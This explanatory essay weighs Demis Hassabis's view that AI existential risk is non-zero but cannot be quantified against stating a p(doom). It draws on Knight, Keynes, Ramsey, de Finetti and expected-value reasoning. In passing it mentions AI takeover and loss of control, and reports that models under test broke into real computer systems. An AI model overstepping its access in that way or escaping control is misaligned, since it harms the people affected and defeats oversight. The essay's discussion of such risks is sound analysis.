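# Demis Hassabis's view that AI existential risk is non-zero but cannot be quantified, compared with the alternatives

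## What it means to put a probability on an event that has never happened

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems, or people using them, will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects. Researchers and company heads disagree about how large the risk is and whether anyone can sensibly put a number on it. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, holds that the risk is above zero but that nobody can quantify it, while many of his peers quote percentages. Judging between these views requires some terms, most of which are much older than AI.

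### Existential risk and p(doom)

"Existential" covers more than extinction. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, separate existential from catastrophic risks by whether humanity could recover. A catastrophe affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, and civilisation eventually rebuilds, as Europe did after the Black Death. Humanity cannot recover from an existential disaster, because either everyone is dead or the survivors have permanently lost control of their future, for instance to AI systems or to a totalitarian regime that no one can remove. Usage varies, though. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) explicitly uses the common abbreviation "x-risk" to mean only extinction by AI.

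P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The name follows the standard notation P(A), the probability of an event A. The term began as shorthand and something of a dark joke among the rationalists, an online community devoted to clearer reasoning. The programmer Tim Tyler was apparently the first to use it, in a 2009 comment on the community's forum, LessWrong. The term spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI.

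AI existential risk came back into the news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, resigned in a series of posts that accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%.

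Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that this time two people still working at Anthropic backed the charge. Both companies had also disclosed that summer that models under test had broken into real computer systems, so readers could connect the warning to actual incidents. By October, the economist Harford (2026) was calling the term P(doom) "suddenly mainstream" in *The problem with P(doom)*.

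### One term, several questions

People who quote a p(doom) often mean different things by it. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some mean literal extinction. Others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Grey and Segerie add that many experts give no time span, and the estimates depend heavily on what each expert assumes about how AI will develop and how institutions will respond.

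One researcher can give different probabilities for several outcomes, and almost any of them could fairly be reported as his "p(doom)". Grey and Segerie list Paul Christiano, who once ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI, at 46%. That was his probability, in 2023, that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 20% probability that most humans die within those ten years and 22% for an AI takeover. He gave 15% for a takeover by systems that humans, rather than other AIs, had built, and something like 50% for that if nobody tried to prevent it.

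Comparing across people is harder still:

| Figure | Outcome | Time span | Assumes that someone builds powerful AI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger: above 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade | No |
| Mean answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers: 14.4% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | The next 100 years | No |
| Christiano: 46% | An irreversibly ruined future, with or without extinction | Ten years from the arrival of powerful AI | Yes |

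(Grey and Segerie, who report the survey's mean, shorten its outcome to "extinction risk", which drops half of the question.)

The survey's 14.4% over a century is a far lower risk than Hubinger's 10% per decade. If the risk were the same in every decade, Hubinger's figure would compound to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, over a century, and the survey's would be about 1.5% per decade. The constant rate is only an assumption for comparison, and many of those who worry about AI risk expect most of the danger to fall around the arrival of very capable systems. But the gap is too large for the choice of model to explain.

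The last column matters as much. Ignoring any route to doom that doesn't pass through AGI (artificial general intelligence, in Hassabis's usage a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain), the relation is:

P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom, given AGI)

Two people can agree about how dangerous AGI is and still report different values of p(doom). Suppose both put the chance of doom at 20% if AGI arrives. The one who is certain that it will arrive within the period they are discussing reports a p(doom) of 20%, while the one who gives it a 50% chance of arriving reports 10%.

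People also drop the conditions attached to a number when they repeat it. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate for "within the next decade" and, a few lines later, gives the same figure as the chance that AI will destroy humanity by 2030. That shortens the period from ten years to about four. At a constant rate, a 10% chance over the decade would mean a chance closer to 4% by 2030.

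### Frequency and credence

Even if two people agree on the outcome, the deadline and the conditions, it is unclear what kind of fact a 10% probability would be.

In one sense, a probability is a frequency, the share of trials in which an event happens over a long run of trials. An insurer who puts a driver's chance of an accident this year at 5% bases the figure on records of many similar drivers. A frequency therefore needs a reference class, a set of cases similar enough to count together. The arrival of machines more capable than people has no obvious reference class. One candidate could be past technologies, none of which has caused human extinction. Another could be encounters between a species and a more intelligent competitor, many of which went badly for the weaker side. The estimate depends almost entirely on which class is chosen, and counting cases cannot show which one to choose.

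The other sense is credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. People often have credences about one-off events, such as whether a defendant is guilty or a merger will go through. A standard way to measure a credence is to offer someone a choice between two tickets. One pays a prize if the merger goes through, and the other pays the same prize if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. If the person is indifferent between the tickets when 30 of the balls are red, their credence in the merger is 0.3. The test needs a small change for extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the prize. Instead of choosing a ticket, the person just says which event seems more likely.

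Credences are personal, so two people can look at the same evidence and hold different ones without either having miscounted anything. But each person's credences have to be consistent with one another. A broad event must be at least as probable as any narrower event contained in it, so the chance of "extinction or disempowerment" can't be lower than the chance of extinction.

Survey results can give an event a higher probability when the question names one specific cause than when it allows any cause. Nolan reports that in a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. When the question named loss of control over advanced AI as the cause, the typical answer was 10%, although loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. These are group figures, so each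 researcher may have been consistent, but they suggest that the answers depended partly on the wording of the question.

For an unprecedented event, credence is the only kind of probability available. Grey and Segerie define p(doom) as a subjective probability and say that there is no standard method for calculating it. Scribner says there is "no scientific way to determine the odds". Both remarks are correct, but they do not quite settle whether a credence that isn't based on a frequency is worth stating.

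### Knight and Keynes on uncertainty without numbers

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases in which people can measure the odds, either by reasoning from symmetry, as with dice, or by counting. In one of his examples, champagne producers don't know which bottles will burst in the cellar, but the proportion that burst is steady and known, so they treat the loss as a fixed cost and include it in the price. Knight contrasted this with a manufacturer deciding whether to invest heavily in a bigger factory, whose situation is too unlike any other to group with past cases and count successes. He called this "uncertainty", and economists now speak of Knightian uncertainty when people can name the possible outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them.

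Knight accepted that business people like the manufacturer form estimates, act on them, and even have a sense of how far to trust them. But he argued that such an estimate is different in kind from the champagne maker's figure, and that nobody can insure against its being wrong.

John Maynard Keynes went further in *A Treatise on Probability*. He treated a probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, the degree of belief that the evidence makes rational. He argued that evidence sometimes doesn't determine a number, or even which of two conclusions is more probable. Keynes imagined someone setting out for a walk when the barometer is high and the clouds are black. He was prepared to argue that on some such occasions rain is neither more likely than not, nor less likely, nor exactly as likely, and that taking an umbrella is then an arbitrary decision. In a 1937 article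 he wrote "We simply do not know" about matters such as the prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead.

In Keynes's view, the evidence may show that one event is more likely than another, or that an event is more than barely possible, without supporting a percentage. This matters for Hassabis because his claim that the risk is above zero but cannot be quantified would be odd if every rational belief came with an exact number.

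The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey answered Keynes in the 1920s. Ramsey doubted that anyone could perceive the logical relations Keynes described, and proposed to measure belief by how a person would bet. On that approach the walker's choice about the umbrella gives at least a clue to a credence, whatever the walker says about not having one. A follower of Knight can accept this and reply that a number extracted from a forced choice is no better founded than the choice was. (There are also positions in between, which represent belief by a set of probabilities instead of a single one.)

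### Why nobody can score a single extinction forecast

A credence may be personal, but people can still check how good someone's credences are. The usual standard is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 10% if it rains on about one in ten of the days given a 10% chance of rain. The check needs many forecasts. With a hundred, it is easy to tell a true probability of 10% from one of 1%, because the event happens about ten times in the first case and about once in the second.

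A single outcome can barely separate moderate forecasts of extinction from one another. Only survival can be used to compare them, because extinction would leave nobody to do so. Suppose one person gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gives 1%. If humanity survives, the first person had put 90% on that outcome and the second 99%, so it favours the second by a ratio of only 1.1, which is almost no evidence. Survival would discredit a confident near-term forecast, since it would favour the person who said 1% over someone who had said 95% by about twenty to one.

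The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades studying expert predictions, held forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting. Harford observes that for the death of all humans this is "not wholly satisfactory". One alternative is to judge forecasters on other questions and hope that their skill carries over. Harford describes another, a project involving Tetlock in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of increasing size, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to check the forecasts of smaller losses against what happens. This is better than having no feedback, but it assumes that being right about the small disasters is a guide to the largest one, which nobody can test directly.

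### False precision

False precision means stating a figure more exactly than the evidence allows. A farmer tells a walker that the next village is "about ten miles" away, and the walker writes down 16.09 kilometres. The conversion is right, but the decimals come from the conversion factor, and the farmer's guess could easily have been off by a mile.

The survey mean of 14.4% is also given to one decimal place. It summarizes the respondents' answers exactly, but gives no reason to think that the risk is nearer 14% than 10%. False precision is a bigger problem close to certainty. For the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, Grey and Segerie list a p(doom) of 99.9%, while Scribner gives 99.99%. These figures look almost identical, but the first implies a one in a thousand chance of avoiding doom and the second implies one in ten thousand. Christiano asked readers to treat his own percentages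 as having half a significant figure, and said that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after.

Rounding corrects the walker's mistake because the farmer knew roughly how far away the village was. It would also correct p(doom) estimates if people had a rough idea of the risk and were merely adding digits to it. But if Knight's or Keynes's description fits the case better, "about 10%" is open to the same objection as 14.4%. Harford reports that Hinton told the BBC in one interview that a p(doom) of 10% was "not unreasonable", and then that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

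## What Hassabis has said, and how his argument runs

Hassabis shares Hinton's doubt about such estimates but, unlike Hinton, gives no figure. He has held this position since at least early 2024. He is also one of the people building the technology. He co-founded DeepMind in 2010 to create AGI, ran it until August 2026, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

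### His statements since 2024

In February 2024 Hassabis discussed AI existential risk on the technology podcast Hard Fork, in the episode *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis* (The New York Times, 2024). The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) summarized his answer in *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Demis Hassabis*. Hinton disagrees with Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, who thinks the danger is small. Hassabis took their disagreement to show that nobody knows how large the risk is, and called it "nonsense" to put a probability on the outcome. He said he did know that the risk is non-zero. He wanted the field to study it well before AGI is imminent, even if the risk is relatively small, and he hoped to have a better answer in five years.

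Hassabis gave his fullest answer in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, from July 2025. Fridman asked for the probability that human civilisation destroys itself, which covers nuclear war and sets no time limit. Hassabis answered only about AI. He said he has no p(doom) because a number "would imply a level of precision that is not there", and that he doesn't know how other people get theirs. He called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", and found that alone "pretty sobering". Fridman then asked whether he worried more about people misusing AI or about the AI itself. Hassabis thought both were equally important but operated on different timescales. He saw misuse by bad actors as a familiar problem with any new technology, and thought the problem of control would grow as AI systems become more autonomous.

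He returned to the subject in December 2025, in an on-stage interview at a San Francisco summit. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) covers his forecast of AGI and his warning that AI-assisted attacks on energy and water systems are "probably almost already happening now", but not his view of p(doom). The only account of that is a second-hand summary of the video, TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. According to TeamDay, he dismissed precise percentages as "nonsense because no one knows" and added that if the risk is non-zero, people must put significant resources into addressing it. This is close enough to his earlier answers to be believable.

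By May 2026 he sounded more urgent. He thought that safety work "needs to be accelerated", according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), and was discussing possible measures with the heads of other AI companies. Then on 14 July Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, set out his position in writing. Nobody knows for sure what will happen next, he wrote, and "even the experts disagree". He was confident that people can deal with the technical risks, but only if they give themselves enough time, and he didn't think they were doing so. (Most of the essay proposes an American standards body to test the most capable models.)

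Three weeks later Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind, so he made all of these statements about the risk while running a company that sold AI models. According to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), he became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, and expected the change to let him concentrate on the wider development of AGI, which he called "close at hand". Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, linked the reorganisation to delayed models and a string of departures.

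### The argument in steps

Hassabis has never laid his reasoning out formally, but the Fridman interview and the essay together give an argument with six steps:

1. Nobody knows what AI systems will be able to do, how fast they will take off (that is, how abruptly their abilities will grow), or how controllable they will be.
2. The experts disagree about the danger.
3. So any single probability would be falsely precise.
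4. Even so, the risk is above zero and probably large enough to matter.
5. The stakes are enormous in both directions.
6. So the sensible course is "cautious optimism", with perhaps ten times as much research into the risks as there is now.

The three unknowns in the first step do most to support the third, because uncertainties multiply. Suppose, for simplicity, that a catastrophe happens only if AI becomes powerful enough to cause one, improves too quickly for people to respond, and escapes their control. If the probability of each stage, given the stages before it, could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, the probability of all three could be anywhere from 0.1% (0.1³) to about 73% (0.9³). Moderate uncertainty about each stage therefore leaves the result almost completely uncertain. A full estimate would be more complicated, since a slow takeoff or deliberate misuse could also end in disaster,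 and each would involve different stages.

This calculation supports giving a range at least as well as it supports giving no estimate. A follower of Knight would object that the 10% and the 90% are as made up as any p(doom), and that multiplying them only hides this. Much of the uncertainty about Hassabis's view is over whether he would make the same objection.

The disagreement between experts is a weaker reason to refuse a number. Someone who doesn't know whom to believe could average 15% for Hinton (the middle of the 10% to 20% that Scribner reports) with something near zero for LeCun and get about 7.5%. That may be a bad estimate, but it can be made. To conclude from the disagreement that no number is possible, Hassabis must also believe that nobody can tell whose arguments are better. Mowshowitz was deeply disappointed that Hassabis seemed to believe this. Hassabis has worked on these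 systems for longer than almost anyone and could judge the two men's arguments on their merits instead of treating their reputations as cancelling out.

Hinton gives Hassabis better support than the quarrel with LeCun does. Scribner quotes Hinton telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Hinton and Hassabis therefore have much the same opinion of the numbers, but disagree about whether such a guess is worth stating.

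Hassabis's hopes for AI are as extreme as the fears about it. He told Fridman that AI could cure all diseases, end scarcity and take people to the stars. He also said he would be really worried about humanity if AI were not on its way, given climate change, ageing and limited resources. So he doesn't treat a world without advanced AI as a safe baseline for judging the danger. He calls cautious optimism the only rational response. That is a claim about how to make decisions, and the uncertainty alone doesn't establish it.

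Hassabis's refusal to quantify the risk seems provisional, because he also calls for more research. He told Fridman that these are risks "we can't quite quantify", and that scientists should try to define them more precisely while also reducing them. If he thought the question was meaningless, he would have no reason to expect research to help answer it.

### The lower bound in "non-negligible"

Hassabis commits himself to almost nothing by calling the risk "definitely non-zero." A one-in-a-billion chance that AI kills everyone is non-zero, and with a world population of just over eight billion, it amounts to about eight expected deaths (the number of deaths multiplied by their probability). Nobody would find that risk sobering or increase a research budget tenfold because of it.

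"Non-negligible" is a much stronger claim than "non-zero". A risk is negligible when it is too small to affect what anyone should do, so there has to be some level below which Hassabis would stop worrying, but he hasn't named it. Mowshowitz noticed the same gap in the Hard Fork answer, where Hassabis wanted to prepare for even a relatively small risk but didn't explain what would count as small.

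Suppose the level is one in 10,000. That amounts to more than 800,000 expected deaths, which is somewhat fewer than die on the world's roads in a year, and most people would hesitate to ignore it. Hassabis said only that the risk is "probably" non-negligible, so suppose he thinks it more likely than not that the risk is at least that high. Even if he assumed that in every other case there is no risk at all, his overall credence in catastrophe would have to be above

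½ × 1/10,000 = 1/20,000.

Anyone who gives a probability of at least *q* to the risk being at least *t* has an overall credence of at least *q* × *t*, so saying that the risk is "probably" at least *t* still implies a lower bound, though one smaller than *t*.

This bound is thousands of times lower than Hinton's figure, and it would change with a different definition of "negligible". It contradicts only people who think the danger is too small to bother with. Hassabis's other remarks suggest an upper limit too. According to notes on a podcast by his own company, *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, he describes himself as "in the middle", between famous people who see no risk and people like Hinton who see a lot. He also recommends cautious optimism, which he could hardly do if he thought doom more likely than not. If so, his public statements place his credence between about one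 in 20,000 and one in two. That range is extremely wide, but it means he has not left the question entirely open.

### Three readings of the refusal

Hassabis could mean that no probability exists, as Knight or Keynes might have said. He has called p(doom) "nonsense" and, to Fridman, a "ridiculous notion", and both descriptions suggest this reading. His hope of a better answer in five years is compatible with it, because research can sometimes turn Knightian uncertainty into measurable risk. So is "non-negligible", since Keynes allowed that evidence can support a comparison without supporting a number. But his complaint to Fridman that a number would be too precise fits this reading badly, because it suggests that there is a probability to estimate.

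He could instead mean that the evidence supports only a wide range. This reading fits his complaint about precision, his phrase "can't quite quantify" and his placing himself in the middle. But it would also make his attack on p(doom) too broad, because "somewhere between 1% and 50%" is a p(doom) without false precision. He did not offer a range to Fridman or on Hard Fork, although that would have been an easy way to answer the question.

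Hassabis could instead have a number and be keeping it to himself, and Mowshowitz suspected something like this. He thought the Hard Fork answer was a poor way to think about probabilities privately but "plausibly a smart way to handle public relations", because of how people react to a specific p(doom), and he didn't believe that Hassabis was being "fully genuine". He argued mostly from Hassabis's record, reasoning that someone who had risen so far and won championships at Diplomacy (a board game of negotiation and betrayal) would not give up on a question whenever two authorities disagreed.

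A lab leader does have reason to be vague, even with no wish to play the danger down. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker announce a one-in-ten chance that its next generation of planes ends in catastrophe. A chief executive who gave a figure could expect journalists and legislators to repeat it without that uncertainty.

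But Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, said that he hated the term p(doom) and then put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He kept his job, so the pressure on lab leaders to hide a high figure can't be overwhelming. Hassabis's answer is a poor way to calm people down, since he volunteers that the risk is sobering and that research into it is perhaps a tenth of what it should be. He also told Fridman outright that he has no number, which would be false if he were hiding one. Mowshowitz's suspicion could still be right, but the interviews give little reason to prefer it to the simpler explanation that Hassabis has a vague sense of the risk and dislikes turning it into a percentage.

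### He does give probabilities for AGI

Hassabis is much more willing to give numbers for the arrival of AGI, which has also never happened. At Davos in January 2026, the moderator of a debate with Amodei reminded him of his 2025 forecast, a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He replied that he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the transcript in Versolexis' *Full discussion*. That April, he told the investor Harry Stebbings that he had "a probability distribution around the timings", according to Versolexis' *Demis Hassabis*.

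He didn't stay on it for long. The Chinese news site The Paper traces his forecasts from April to October in 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), and Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports the latest one in English. With the forecast from the San Francisco summit, they make this series:

| When he spoke | His forecast for AGI | The dates this implies |
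| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 50% chance by the end of the decade | Even odds by about 2030 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years away | Late 2030 to late 2035 |
| April 2026 | A very good chance within 5 years | By spring 2031 |
| June 2026 | 3 to 5 years, and wrong by a year at most | Mid-2029 to mid-2031, or a year either side |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

This is awkward for him because his reasons for not giving a p(doom) also look like reasons for not forecasting AGI. AGI has no track record and no obvious reference class, experts disagree about when it will come and what it is, and nobody knows how the technology will develop.

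The best reply is that forecasters can estimate when AGI will arrive by extrapolating trends. Developers know how much computing power they have used each year and how their models' test scores have risen, and they can project both forward. They can also see partial progress, because each new model can do some of what AGI would have to do. No similar evidence exists for extinction. An estimate of that risk depends on how machines that nobody has built yet will behave, and on how companies and governments will respond to them.

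This is partly right, but Hassabis's forecasts don't rest on trends alone. At the summit he guessed that AGI would need one or two more breakthroughs as important as the Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, in addition to scaling up existing methods. Nobody can predict the date of a breakthrough by extrapolating a trend. One of the three unknowns he gave Fridman as his reasons for having no p(doom), "how fast are they going to take off", is also partly a question of timing.

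The table also gives reason to doubt that trends fix the date at all closely. The latest date in the October 2026 forecast is about a year before the earliest date in the December 2025 one, although the two were made less than eleven months apart. The December forecast also fit poorly with the 50% figure, since "5 to 10 years" put most of the probability after 2030. He was right to change his mind if the evidence changed, and nobody should hold an off-the-cuff answer on stage to the standard of a published model. But he evidently finds it worthwhile to give numbers that may be off by several years, and by that standard a rough number for the risk could be worthwhile too.

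A better defence is that people will be able to check his AGI forecasts. By the end of 2029 they will know whether the latest one was right, if they agree on what counts as AGI. People already disagree about that. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declared in September 2026 that humanity had already entered the AGI era. Hassabis sets a higher bar and has proposed testing for it by giving a system only the scientific knowledge available before 1901 and seeing whether it can work out what Einstein published in 1905. With a definition like that, a forecaster can be clearly wrong about AGI and learn from it, whereas no one would be left to learn from a wrong forecast of survival.

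This is a good reason to trust a number about AGI more than a number about extinction, but it doesn't justify having a distribution for one and nothing at all for the other. Hassabis would be more consistent if he gave a range for the risk, as he does for the dates, and widened or narrowed it as he learned more, though the range for the risk should be much wider. So his forecasts of AGI count heavily against the reading that no probability exists, and much less against the reading that the evidence supports only a range.

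His new dates also affect how large he should think the risk is, whether or not he puts a number on it. If the chance of AGI by 2030 rises from 50% to, say, 80%, and the chance of doom given AGI stays the same, p(doom) by 2030 rises by 60%, whatever it was to begin with. In his essay, Hassabis makes safety depend on having enough time, so by his own account an earlier AGI should also be more dangerous. Unless safety research has sped up enough to compensate, he should think the risk by 2030 grew considerably during 2026.

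The earlier dates also leave less time for the research that was supposed to provide an answer. On Hard Fork in February 2024, Hassabis said he hoped to have a better answer in five years, by early 2029, and didn't want to leave the question until the eve of AGI. Mowshowitz took the five-year estimate as a sign that Hassabis didn't expect AGI very soon. By October 2026 Hassabis was forecasting AGI between late 2028 and late 2029, so the better answer and AGI are now due at about the same time.

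### Two colleagues who share his doubt

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, gave almost the same answer as Hassabis in August 2026. "It's not zero," she told Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds*, and anything beyond that would be "just me guessing". She attributes this to being an engineer. Unlike Hassabis, she doesn't add that the risk is non-negligible. But in 2023 they both signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and it would be strange to sign that about a negligible risk. She also describes giving a number as guessing rather than as nonsense. A person can guess at a quantity with little confidence in the guess, so her answer fits a very wide range of probabilities better than it fits the view that there is no probability at all.

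Ibrahim is also more even-handed. When Royle asked about Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter by 2036, she was just as sceptical, because she doesn't think anyone can predict what the future will look like. Hassabis is less strict about optimistic predictions. He estimated, both to Fridman and in his essay, that AI will have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. He hedges the estimate, and the size of an effect isn't a probability. But he is still putting a number on something unprecedented, and that number depends on what AI will be able to do and how fast it will take off, two of the three things he says nobody knows.

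Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, answered the question differently in 2011, when the company was about a year old. Alexander Kruel, a member of LessWrong, was asking researchers a standard set of questions about AI risk. Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. Kruel also asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg replied that it depended a lot on the definitions, and that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction within a million years. He said he didn't know how likely extinction within a year was. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," he wrote, adding that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

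Like Hassabis, Legg thought that nobody had a good estimate of the risk, and he too was far more definite about dates than about danger. But he gave a range, 5% to 50%, which is too wide to be called falsely precise and is also informative. Even a 5% chance of extinction within a year of human-level AI is a far more alarming claim than "non-negligible". Legg gave this answer fifteen years ago and spoke only for himself, so it isn't evidence of what Hassabis privately believes. It does show that someone can accept Hassabis's main premise and still tell people roughly how worried to be.

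## The case for stating a number

Legg said he was guessing, but Kruel learned far more from his guess than he would have from "non-negligible". People who think Hassabis should also give a number argue that he must already have some degree of belief about the risk, because he acts on one. They also argue that nobody else can understand or check that belief until he gives a number.

### Betting odds and the Dutch book

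The argument usually starts from Ramsey's proposal to measure belief by betting. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti independently arrived at much the same idea around 1930 and later summed up his view as "probability does not exist". He meant that there is no true probability of rain tomorrow for a forecaster to discover, only people who are more or less confident that it will rain. If he was right, the objection that "no one knows" the chance of catastrophe does not count against p(doom), since in that sense no one knows the chance of anything. A person's p(doom) is a measure of their own confidence that catastrophe will happen, which they are well placed to know.

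De Finetti measured confidence by price. In his method, a person is offered a ticket that pays $1 if, say, a merger goes through, and names the price at which they would be equally happy to buy or sell it. If they answer $0.30, their credence in the merger is 0.3. They can name any price for one ticket, but their prices for different tickets have to be consistent with one another.

If someone's prices are inconsistent, a bookmaker can make a Dutch book against them, which is a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens. Suppose they pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the merger goes through, and another $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if it falls through. Exactly one ticket will pay, so they have spent $1.20 to collect $1 and are certain to lose $0.20. If they priced both tickets at $0.40, the bookmaker could buy the pair from them for $0.80 and collect $1. They are safe only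 if the two prices add up to $1, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. More generally, a bookmaker can construct a sure loss for someone if and only if their prices break a rule of probability.

Real answers about AI can fail this test. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the typical researcher gave 5% for an AI catastrophe from any cause and 10% for one caused by loss of control. Assuming all bets are paid, a single person who held both opinions would sell for $0.05 a ticket that pays $1 after any AI catastrophe, and buy for $0.10 a ticket that pays $1 only after a loss-of-control catastrophe. They would lose $0.05 if there were no catastrophe, and the same if loss of control caused one, because the two payouts would cancel. If a catastrophe came about in some other way, they would owe $1 and lose $1.05 in total. The mistake is obvious when the two numbers are side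 by side, but nobody could find it in answers like "non-negligible" and "a real concern".

The Dutch book argument doesn't prove that everyone has a number. Someone who turns down every bet can't lose money, so the argument could show that Hassabis has a number only if there were a bet he couldn't turn down. De Finetti also assumed that people will name one price for both buying and selling a bet. A person with separate buying and selling prices can avoid a sure loss without having a single credence. Consistency doesn't make a number accurate either, since a p(doom) of 1% and a p(doom) of 90% can each be consistent with a person's other credences.

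### Spending as a bet that nobody can turn down

Supporters of stating a number point to safety spending. A government has to decide how much to spend on reducing AI risk, because spending nothing is also a decision, and any amount it chooses means acting as if the risk lay within some range.

Write *p* for the chance of catastrophe, *f* for the fraction of that risk that a safety programme would remove, *V* for the value of avoiding the catastrophe and *C* for the cost of the programme. Judged by expected value (the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, added together), the programme is worth funding if

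*p* × *f* × *V* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*f* × *V*).

A government that values a life at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, would value eight billion lives at $80 quadrillion, even if it gave future generations no weight. If it funds a $1 billion programme that it expects to remove 1% of the risk, it is treating *p* as higher than about one in 800,000. If it then turns down a $100 billion programme that would remove another 1%, it is treating *p* as lower than one in 8,000. Ministers who also say they agree with Hinton that the risk is 10% or more would have to explain why they turned down the second programme, because at 10%, removing 1% of the risk would be worth $80 trillion, most of the world's annual economic output.

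The ministers' choices reveal only the product of *p*, *f* and *V*, and *f* is at least as hard to estimate as *p*. They could believe that the risk is 10% and that the $100 billion programme would achieve almost nothing, or they could be following a rule that doesn't multiply by probabilities at all. So nobody can infer a p(doom) from a budget alone. But a person who recommends a particular amount of effort has made some judgement about the size of the danger and how much of it the effort would remove. Hassabis wants perhaps ten times as much research into the risks. If he means that figure seriously, he has some reason for preferring ten times to twice or a thousand times, and it would help other people to know that reason.

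A calculation by Gowers seems at first to avoid the problem. In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal in mathematics, announced that he was setting up a Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Gowers joined its advisory panel, not because he shared Tsimerman's level of concern but because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He reasoned in October that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by "0.1%", the work is surely worth doing, because it saves more than eight million lives in expectation:

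0.001 × 8.2 billion = 8.2 million.

The answer shows that he means 0.1 percentage points. Going from 10% to 9.9% saves as many expected lives as going from 1% to 0.9%, so the calculation depends on the change in *p*, not its level. This seems to suit Hassabis well, since he could support the research on these grounds without having a p(doom).

The level of risk still matters, though, because it affects how many points research can remove. Safety research is more likely to prevent some share of the disasters that would otherwise happen than to remove a fixed number of points. If the risk is 10%, research that prevents one disaster in a hundred removes 0.1 points and saves the eight million lives Gowers cites. If the risk is 1%, it saves about 820,000. At one in 20,000, the lower bound that Hassabis's words imply on a modest reading of "negligible", it saves about 4,100. No research can remove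 0.1 points from a risk that is already below 0.1%. Gowers gives no level of his own and says he is far too uncertain to argue for a particular position, but the level would matter to him. He wonders whether he could look his baby grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years.

### Whether a made-up number beats no number

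Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013) that even a made-up number usually does more good than harm. He describes a probability class in which the teacher asked students to imagine a 5% chance per month that their computer would break down. One student objected that he had no idea whether it would break and would be making the number up. Alexander answers that even a made-up 5% reflects the student's knowledge that computers don't break in most months. If the true figure were 20%, the guess would be wrong by a factor of four, or 15 percentage points, while a number picked at random between 0 and 100 would miss by 34 points on average.

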